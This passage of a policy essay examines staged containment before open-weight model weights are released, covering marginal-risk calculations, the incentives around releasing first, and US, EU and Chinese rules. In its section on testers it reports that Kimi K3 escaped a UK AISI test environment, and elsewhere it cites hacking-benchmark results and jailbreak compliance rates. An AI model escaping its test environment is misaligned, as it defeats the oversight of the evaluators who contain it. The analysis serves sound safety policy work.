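The lag may grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, could fall up to nine months behind. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced processors to Chinese companies, and American developers have made their models harder to distil. If these measures work, a closed developer that restricts a model will give defenders more time.

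GLM-5.3's two-week delay is short compared with any of these figures. It is about 15% of Raschka's 93 days, 12% of four months and 7% of six or seven months. The stage added two weeks to the months that defenders with access to the best closed models could already have spent preparing. The extra time mattered more to defenders without that access.

A developer can use its expected lead to estimate how much of the harm it can prevent. Suppose the harm and benefit of the model in the earlier example are spread evenly over two years, and a rival will publish an equal model after m months. If tests find the model dangerous, withholding it changes only what happens in those m months. The delay falls at the beginning, when no substitute exists, so its cost stays at 5. The value of the stage is then:

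49 × m/24 − 5

The stage is worth 49 before subtracting the cost of delay and 44 after. With a lead of seven months it is worth about 9, and with a lead of four months about 3. If the lead is less than about two and a half months, the stage loses more than it saves.

This result is discouraging for open-weight developers, because their lead over each other can be much shorter than the lead of closed models over open ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released about a month apart, had the same general score. With a one-month lead, the stage in the example produces a net loss of about 3. But if users can reach the model through a hosted service during the stage, and the harm from delay falls from 5 to 1, the same stage produces a net gain of about 1. A developer with close competitors therefore has a strong reason to limit the burden its stage places on users.

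### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

General scores can be a poor guide to a particular danger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. In July, British and American government institutes had found a much wider gap in hacking tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
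|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks on which the model took full control of the target | Not listed | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

UK AISI and CAISI published these results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3. Moonshot released the weights four days later, on 27 July, according to Forkast. It had already announced that date, and four days would have left little time to repair a dangerous model. But the evaluation gave people an independent estimate of the model's hacking ability before they could download it, unlike CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.3.

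The institutes called their results preliminary and ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They switched off the American models' safeguards, which made the comparison of ability fairer. But they did not report training Kimi K3 further, so the results do not show how capable a skilled team could make it. Even for the unaltered model, failing all 41 tasks would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% if the tasks were a random sample of similar ones.

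Kimi K3 also completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable American models did so in six or seven. If one in ten is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

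*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, in The Decoder, raises distillation as one possible explanation for the gap. Leading models refuse many requests for attacks, which keeps those attacks out of the training data of models that copy them. An open-weight model could therefore match the leaders in general ability well before it matched them in hacking. The gap may not last, however. A month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3, although the two models tied on the Intelligence Index. GLM-5.3 thus added a great deal to the attack-building ability people could already download, but almost nothing to the general ability.

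Refusals matter to the comparison too. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test.

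A fair baseline for the risk added by an open-weight model has to measure what attackers can get from a comparable hosted model with its safeguards on, and how much effort it takes them. If an open-weight model were as capable as the hosted model Opus 4.7, it would add nearly all of its ability for an attacker whom Opus 4.7 refuses. It would add less for an attacker who can trick Opus 4.7 or who has stolen an account with fewer restrictions. A developer that compares only the two models' abilities could wrongly conclude that the open-weight model would add no risk.

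No government had independently assessed GLM-5.2 when its weights were released on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at the time, with abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had published no hacking scores, so outsiders could not have used its announcement to judge the marginal risk.

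### Small additions and a rising total

Thinking Machines relied mainly on marginal risk when it decided to publish its Inkling models, though it calls a finding that a model adds no new dangerous ability "important but not sufficient".

One weakness of the standard is that many small additions can produce a large total, as OpenAI's researchers warned in their study of gpt-oss. Suppose people can already do 100 units of harm with the strongest published model, and a rule permits any release that adds no more than 10% to the current total. If each new model adds the full 10%, the total more than doubles after eight releases.

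| Release | Added by this release | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 |
| 1st | 10 | 110 |
| 4th | 13 | 146 |
| 8th | 19 | 214 |
| 12th | 29 | 314 |

Every release passes, but after twelve releases the total has more than tripled. If society could cope with no more than 200 units, the eighth release would exceed that limit, even though its developer would have added no larger a share than anyone else. At one release a month, this would take eight months.

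A fixed baseline would prevent this. If every developer had to compare its model with what people could download on 1 January, the eighth model would count as adding 114 units instead of 19. But a fixed baseline would also attribute to the eighth developer the harm that the previous seven releases made possible.

The standard also gives the least careful developer too much influence. Suppose most developers refuse to publish anything above 200 units, but one publishes a model at 250. A second developer with a model at 255 can now say that it adds only 2%. The first release has raised the baseline for everyone, so the others can follow without breaking their own rules. GLM-5.3 has had this effect for hacking, because any developer whose open-weight model is no better at building attacks can now argue that the model adds little.

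An absolute standard avoids both problems by stopping every model above a set level, whatever others have published. Critics reply that it would block models whose release adds no risk. If a model at 250 units is already available, blocking one at 210 may prevent no harm, while its developer loses customers and its users lose whatever it does better. Critics also object that the rule would penalize a careful developer because another developer had released a model.

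This reply is strong when the two models are interchangeable, although lawful users would then also lose little from the block. But an equally capable model can still add risk by being easier to run. In UK AISI's tests, one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 would cover 11 attempts with the Claude models and 840 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model got less far on average, but a model as capable as Claude at DeepSeek's price would let an attacker try many more targets.

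The two standards work better together. A developer could use an absolute level of ability to decide whether a model needs a full containment stage, and marginal risk to decide whether withholding it would still achieve anything. The most demanding tests would then apply to the model that would raise the baseline, where a containment stage can prevent the most harm. Kapoor and colleagues do not offer marginal risk as a complete rule for releases. Their framework leaves out the benefits of a release, the downsides of withholding a model, and risks nobody has yet thought of.

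### The incentive to release first

A developer may believe that everyone would be safer if all developers staged their releases but still decide not to stage its own. Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to publish equally capable models. The numbers in the table are invented and combine each developer's profits with the value it places on avoiding a disaster.

| | B stages its release | B publishes at once |
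|---|---|---|
| A stages its release | 4 for each | 1 for A, 3 for B |
| A publishes at once | 3 for A, 1 for B | 2 for each |

A does better to match B's choice. If B stages its release, A gets 4 by staging too and only 3 by publishing at once. If B publishes at once, staging alone would lose A customers and prevent little harm. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Both developers prefer that both stage, but each will do so only if it trusts the other to do the same. With these numbers, A should stage if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to stage.

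Trust becomes harder with more rivals. If one early release would spoil the arrangement, and each rival is independently 90% likely to wait, the chance that all of them wait is 53% with six rivals and 48% with seven. With seven, A would publish at once, even though each rival, taken alone, would probably have waited.

Developers in this position mainly need reliable information about each other. They could announce their stages in advance, agree on a minimum length for them, and let an outside body confirm that the weights are still on secured machines. No one would need to punish a developer for publishing early, since no developer would gain by publishing while the others waited.

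The problem is harder if the first release wins lasting customers. Suppose publishing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each developer then does better by publishing at once, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4 by waiting. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promises do not solve it, because each developer gains by breaking its own. A penalty of 2 for skipping the stage would work. Publishing alone would then be worth 3, less than the 4 from waiting together, and publishing when the other also publishes would be worth 0, less than the 1 from waiting alone.

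Some evidence suggests that developers lose less by waiting than the dilemma assumes. The research firm RedMonk found in September 2026 that the time between announcing a model and publishing its weights was growing, and that the reasons for the delay were shifting from safety reviews to business, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. A company that sells hosted access can profit from delaying the weights, because customers have to use its service in the meantime. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both had hosted periods of about two weeks, so neither company gave the other much of a lead by waiting.

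Customers also change models readily. RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. If customers switch this easily, a developer that publishes two weeks late may lose only two weeks of sales. But a company could also become more anxious to publish, since a rival's new model can take its customers quickly. Developers that earn nothing from hosting have the most to lose by waiting.

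A shared gate, where the same tests and stopping conditions apply to all comparable models, would change the public benefit of a stage as well as developers' incentives. Suppose the gate reduced the baseline, the share of harm and benefit that would arise whatever one developer did, from 90% to 40%. The value of one developer's stage in the earlier example would rise from 4.4 to 26.4, because far fewer dangerous substitutes would be available. The gate would also stop a careless developer from raising the baseline for the others.

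Developers who share release tests also share the tests' mistakes. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, they may miss it in every developer's model, whereas separate teams using different methods might have found it in one. A false alarm could also keep several models from users at once. And a single capable developer outside the arrangement could publish a comparable model, making everyone else's containment stage no more valuable than it was before the arrangement.

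## Laws and standards that would require a stage

A law could require the same containment stage for all developers in a country, or for all those that sell there. As of November 2026, the United States, the European Union and China had no law requiring developers to keep a model's weights on secured machines until an outside body had tested the model. They relied on monitoring, disclosure, export controls, and safety duties that developers mostly carry out themselves.

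### What a requirement has to specify

A workable rule has to specify which models it covers, who tests them, how long the stage lasts, what result a model must achieve, who may refuse the release, and what happens after a breach.

Developers need to know whether a rule covers their model before anyone tests it, so lawmakers often use the amount of computing that went into training. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is:

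C ≈ 6 · N · D

Training computation can be estimated as six times the number of weights a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens it trained on. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion weights for each token, so by this estimate it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold in several rules, only after training on 417 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. If GLM-5.3 used all of its 753 billion weights for every token, it would reach the threshold after 22 trillion. A rule based on computation alone could therefore fail to cover GLM-5.3 despite its hacking skills.

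Size can also be misleading. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its 2024 report, notes that people make sexual images of children with models well below 10 billion weights, the minimum size for a "dual-use" model under US policy at the time. A rule could use computation or size to choose models for a quick test of ability, and use the results to determine which ones need a full stage.

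A developer knows its own model best but benefits if the model passes its tests. Outside testers are more independent, but they need deep access to the model and secure machines of their own. According to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute but did not try to break into other companies' sites.

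The stage needs a minimum length, so that testers have time to finish, and a deadline for the testers, so that a slow agency cannot block a model indefinitely by failing to act. Outside assessments of GLM-5.3 suggest that two weeks would be too short. The rule also has to specify whether the developer may publish if the deadline passes without a decision. Allowing publication would let models be released before an understaffed agency has finished reviewing them, while forbidding it would make the developer and its users wait for the agency.

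The pass mark has to exist before the results do, and it should apply to the most dangerous version that testers can build. Someone must then have the power to refuse. This matters more than the penalty, because a fine cannot bring the files back. A penalty still deters a breach if:

d · F > G

F is the fine, d is the chance that the authorities detect the breach and impose the fine, and G is what the developer gains by breaking the rule. d is close to 1 if a company openly publishes a model during its stage, but much lower if the company runs a careless test.

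### Monitoring and voluntary review in the United States

NTIA weighed three approaches in 2024: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. The restrictions it considered included a compulsory staged release, in which developers would widen access gradually while they evaluated the effects. Another would require a government agency to approve a model's licence before the weights came out. One commenter, Anthony Barrett, proposed that developers publish weights only after a secured release had revealed no substantial harm over "a sufficient time period" and they had enough confidence in their management of the risks.

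NTIA thought restrictions on releasing model weights could make biological weapons harder to design, for example by limiting access to models trained on biological data. It also expected restrictions to hinder outside examination of models, slow safety research and push investment abroad. It chose monitoring because it judged the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The government would collect and evaluate evidence about models and be ready to restrict releases if the risks grew.

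Monitoring avoids delaying developers before anyone has found a danger, and it gives a government time to hire people who can test models. But if officials examine open-weight models only after release, they cannot prevent the release of the first one found to be dangerous. Closed models, which NTIA also wanted to monitor, can provide earlier warning because they often gain an ability months before open-weight models do. That warning is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it before the weights are released.

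In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) states that open-weight models made by US companies are reportedly exempt and that the White House has no current plans to publish the framework. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what result would count as a failure. The reported exemption covers the releases that a developer cannot reverse. American companies can still have their open-weight models tested, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did, but the review gives them no incentive to do so.

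California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so it covers publishing weights. Developers must publish a report on a new model before or when they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets no pass mark or waiting period, so a company can publish the report and the weights on the same day.

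An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that it selected models by cost and computation when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### Export controls before and after publication

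US export law already lets the government refuse to license exports. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Before publication, the developer's machines are such a chokepoint because an identifiable company still holds the files. A licence requirement can stop that company from sending them to a foreign recipient. It can also stop the company from offering them for public download, which would give them to foreigners along with everyone else.

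The Commerce Department can use this power quickly, as it did with the order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in June 2026. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that the order was an "is informed" requirement, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular items without first writing a general rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department's letter relies on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets the department require a licence for specific exports.

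Such letters are a poor substitute for a stage, because a developer cannot prepare for a test without knowing the pass mark or when the test will come. The June letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later, and afterwards the company and the administration still had to work out "a repeatable process for future model releases".

The letter also concerned hosted models, and lawyers disagree about whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreign user's request. Sending someone the weights is more clearly a transfer. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department required licences to export the weights of certain closed models, but it exempted published weights because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical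 reason for the exemption: nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. That is a good reason not to restrict weights that are already public, but it does not justify exempting their first publication, when containment is still possible.

The department told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, and revoked it in November 2026 as part of new controls on AI chips, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that might supply large amounts of computing to firms from restricted countries. Limiting chips can slow the training of future models but does not affect models already published.

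Any US rule that made developers get permission before publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, and no court has settled whether that challenge would succeed. Several organisations told NTIA that weights deserve the protection that some courts have given to source code. Courts have not always applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding legal test, to restraints on publishing code, although *The Open Weight Paradox* claims that they consistently do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but applied a less demanding test, because the law at issue targeted what the code did. The same reasoning might support requiring a containment stage for models that can carry out attacks. Weights are also further from ordinary speech than source code is, since nobody writes or reads them as text.

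### European duties and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models whether or not their weights are public. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU's market. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. By the earlier estimate, GLM-5.3 would reach the EU threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its generation.

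Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's duties, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. These exemptions do not apply if the model poses systemic risk. A developer may also lose them through its licence terms. GLM-5.3's licence, for example, requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review, so it may not count as free and open-source.

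Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies may follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. Its signatories also set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and use them to decide whether to release a model. They report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office and must generally involve independent evaluators. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that, under the code, developers of open-weight models should concentrate on safeguards before release because they cannot easily monitor the models afterwards.

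This comes closer than any other existing law to requiring a stage, but the developer still chooses the criteria and decides whether its model meets them. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. The Commission can later ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this would work only for a hosted model.

The duties can pass to someone who alters a model. Tse and colleagues explain that they become the provider once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. This rule covers a company that retrains an open-weight model for its customers, but it is little use against someone who anonymously publishes a version with its refusals removed.

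### China's draft on technology exports

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to the commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026). The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six whose export the draft would ban and 17 that would need a licence (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

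The prohibited group includes systems that generate malicious code, adapt it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities are in the licensed group, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

Large models would need a licence if they meet any one of three conditions, which the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) examines in detail.

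| Condition | Which models it catches | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training | No Chinese model released by 20 October; the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Understates models that use few of their weights at a time |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 | A developer can design its model to stay just below |
| "Global leading" level, meaning a top-ten place in public rankings | Depends on the ranking | Can include success in usage or efficiency, which need not be dangerous |

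GLM-5.3 is too small for the second condition, so only the third could apply to it. Evaluators usually need access to a model to rank it publicly, so a developer that published the weights on the day it announced the model might have no ranking to consider beforehand. Hosted access before publication would give evaluators time to rank the model, but the draft does not require it.

China's Ministry of Commerce treats publishing weights as a technology export. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) relay its explanation that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The ministry lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would receive an automatic licence, so a company could generally proceed once it had filed the paperwork. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model for a customer abroad,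 but not to offer the model through an API, website or app.

The draft therefore distinguishes between hosted access and possession of the weights, as an effective gate must. But it would automatically license most open-weight releases, without requiring a safety test or a waiting period. The exception would be a model that contained prohibited technology, which a company could not lawfully export. It is unclear how officials would decide whether a general-purpose model contained such technology.

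The proposed controls do not cover technology that is already public, including technology that a company has open-sourced. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. A government could reduce this incentive by applying the new rule to every model that was unpublished when it announced the draft.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the new catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they sell any of the listed technologies abroad, license them for foreign use or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. The ministry can name further cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights as an example of licensing for foreign use. An open-source licence offered to the whole world might also count, but the announcement does not list public downloads. The registration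 form has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Automatic licensing is still part of the draft, so it does not yet excuse anyone from registration.

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Akin reported on 20 November that registration was in effect, but that it remained unsettled which technologies were controlled and which activities companies must register. The catalogue was still a draft. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that, because of this uncertainty, businesses in India cannot be sure they will be able to download future Chinese models.

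Developers had already changed their releases. Infobae reports that Alibaba introduced its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent removed attack functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, though that was so close to the draft that it may have begun the change for other reasons. Still, the pattern suggests that a government can influence releases just by signalling what it may forbid. It does not show how much capability the changes removed, or how easily someone could train it back in.

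### Zones and tiers

Laws that leave the criteria to developers could take them from a technical standard. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts open-weight models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have altered | Publishes the weights with normal documentation, and watches for reported problems |
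| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards at the developer and on websites that distribute the model | Uses staged release, hosting or access for vetted researchers |
| Red | The model crosses a red line in an area such as hacking or biology | Suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation |

Tse and colleagues base a model's zone on its ability, where people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore move to a safer zone if hospitals improved their defences or DNA companies began to screen orders.

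One argument is that an open-weight model should reach a given zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Suppose society can tolerate 10 units of harm and a host's safeguards prevent 90% of misuse. The host could offer a model capable of causing 100 units of harm without safeguards. If attackers could remove every safeguard from a model with published weights, its developer would have to stop at 10. If the host's safeguards prevented only half of the misuse, the host's limit would fall to 20. The gap between the two thresholds should depend on how well hosted safeguards work in practice.

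The framework also recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for releases that exceed the best closed models, and it allows simplified evaluation for models well below them. Simplified evaluation saves effort, but it could be too lenient when the closed models are dangerous. An open-weight model could trail them by several months and still be the strongest attack tool that anyone can download.

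The framework's zones determine what should happen after an evaluation, and its companion document sets the red lines. But the developer assigns the zone and faces no penalty for choosing the wrong one. A law could adopt the zones and give an independent body the power to check the developer's choice.

Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and test methods. Most models could stay open, while credentialed researchers could download the more dangerous ones through a verified-access programme. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, which offers better containment because they don't receive the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

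Özcan and colleagues base their case for common standards partly on an inconsistency between two companies in 2025. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to people making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In the same month, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on an aggregate of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But without a common test, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had been too cautious or DeepSeek too careless.

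Agreeing on such standards may take years. Özcan and colleagues consider formal certification through bodies such as ISO too slow for AI, and note that national institutes have different priorities. They propose that the institutes start by documenting what open-weight models can do in specific threat scenarios. This documentation would help set a pass mark but would not give anyone the power to enforce it.

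### Compulsory tests, and a trade for openness

Anthropic wants compulsory tests before release for hacking, biological risk and alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). The tests would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. They are compatible with the lower thresholds that Tse and colleagues recommend, since the score needed to pass the same test could differ between models. Anthropic's July statement does not specify the most disputed elements, including the scores, the length of the stage and who could refuse a release.

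*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes offering protection from antitrust law as an incentive to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models.

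Antitrust relief could help developers with more than preventing theft. Those who want a common minimum stage could also need it, because competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law. Laboratories participating in the institute would also have to publish more models than they do now, which could reassure people who fear that safety rules will end open releases. The strongest models could stay closed while the public received other useful models that had passed their tests.

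However, a laboratory that must publish by a certain date to keep its legal protection has a reason to press for a passing test result, as do officials who want American models to compete with Chinese ones. The test can block a release only if failing it excuses the laboratory from the deadline. The institute acknowledges that few models may be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to a company's intellectual property.

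Its evidence on safety also needs careful interpretation. It cites a 2025 government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. This result matters for ordinary products built on the models, but the independent evaluators would also have to test altered versions.

### Capture, flight and enforcement

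Critics fear that established companies will shape a compulsory stage to keep out competitors. Fixed costs are also harder for small developers to bear. If testing and secure computers cost $3 million, they add 0.3% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 30% to that of a $10 million one. Exempting weaker models removes this burden for most start-ups. California's revenue threshold also protects small companies, but it would exempt even one with a dangerous model from some duties. A government could instead pay for the tests, although large laboratories would still employ many of the people who know how to design them. Publishing the methods and pass marks would at least let others challenge a test that favoured those laboratories.

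Governments may control model releases for reasons other than safety. ChinaTalk interprets the draft's controls on large models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and those on hacking tools mainly as protection for state security. A licensing office with both aims might block a safe model to preserve a commercial advantage, or approve a risky one that spreads Chinese technology. A law could limit this by requiring the office to give written reasons that refer only to safety, and by allowing appeals.

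NTIA expected restrictions to drive investment and talent to more permissive countries, and warned that the risks would persist if those countries kept publishing capable models. Anthropic agrees that the risks would persist and says testing would have to be global, including in China. It thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because they threaten China too. China's October draft export controls make such cooperation somewhat more plausible, because the commerce ministry cites misuse by non-state groups as one reason for them. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry also wants to keep AI under human control. But the same policy still includes easy licences for open-source releases.

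A country can make a stage useful without a worldwide agreement. The EU applies its duties to models offered on its market wherever the developer is based, so a company cannot escape them by moving its office. If it refused to serve the EU instead, Europeans might still download the weights from elsewhere. National rules therefore give the most protection when the developers they cover are well ahead of the rest, and less as others catch up.

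A law requiring staged containment can be enforced only before the weights are published. Until then, the authorities have to supervise only the few companies able to train the strongest models, and these have offices, staff, data centres and revenue. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which in many cases would outweigh the profit from publishing a few weeks early. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small to outweigh that profit, though it may be enough to make a company publish a report.

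Leaks are harder to police, because a company that expected to be denied permission to release the weights could let them leak and call it theft, and investigators might never prove otherwise. To deter this, a law would have to make the developer responsible for securing the weights during the stage and penalize poor security even when the authorities cannot identify who leaked them.
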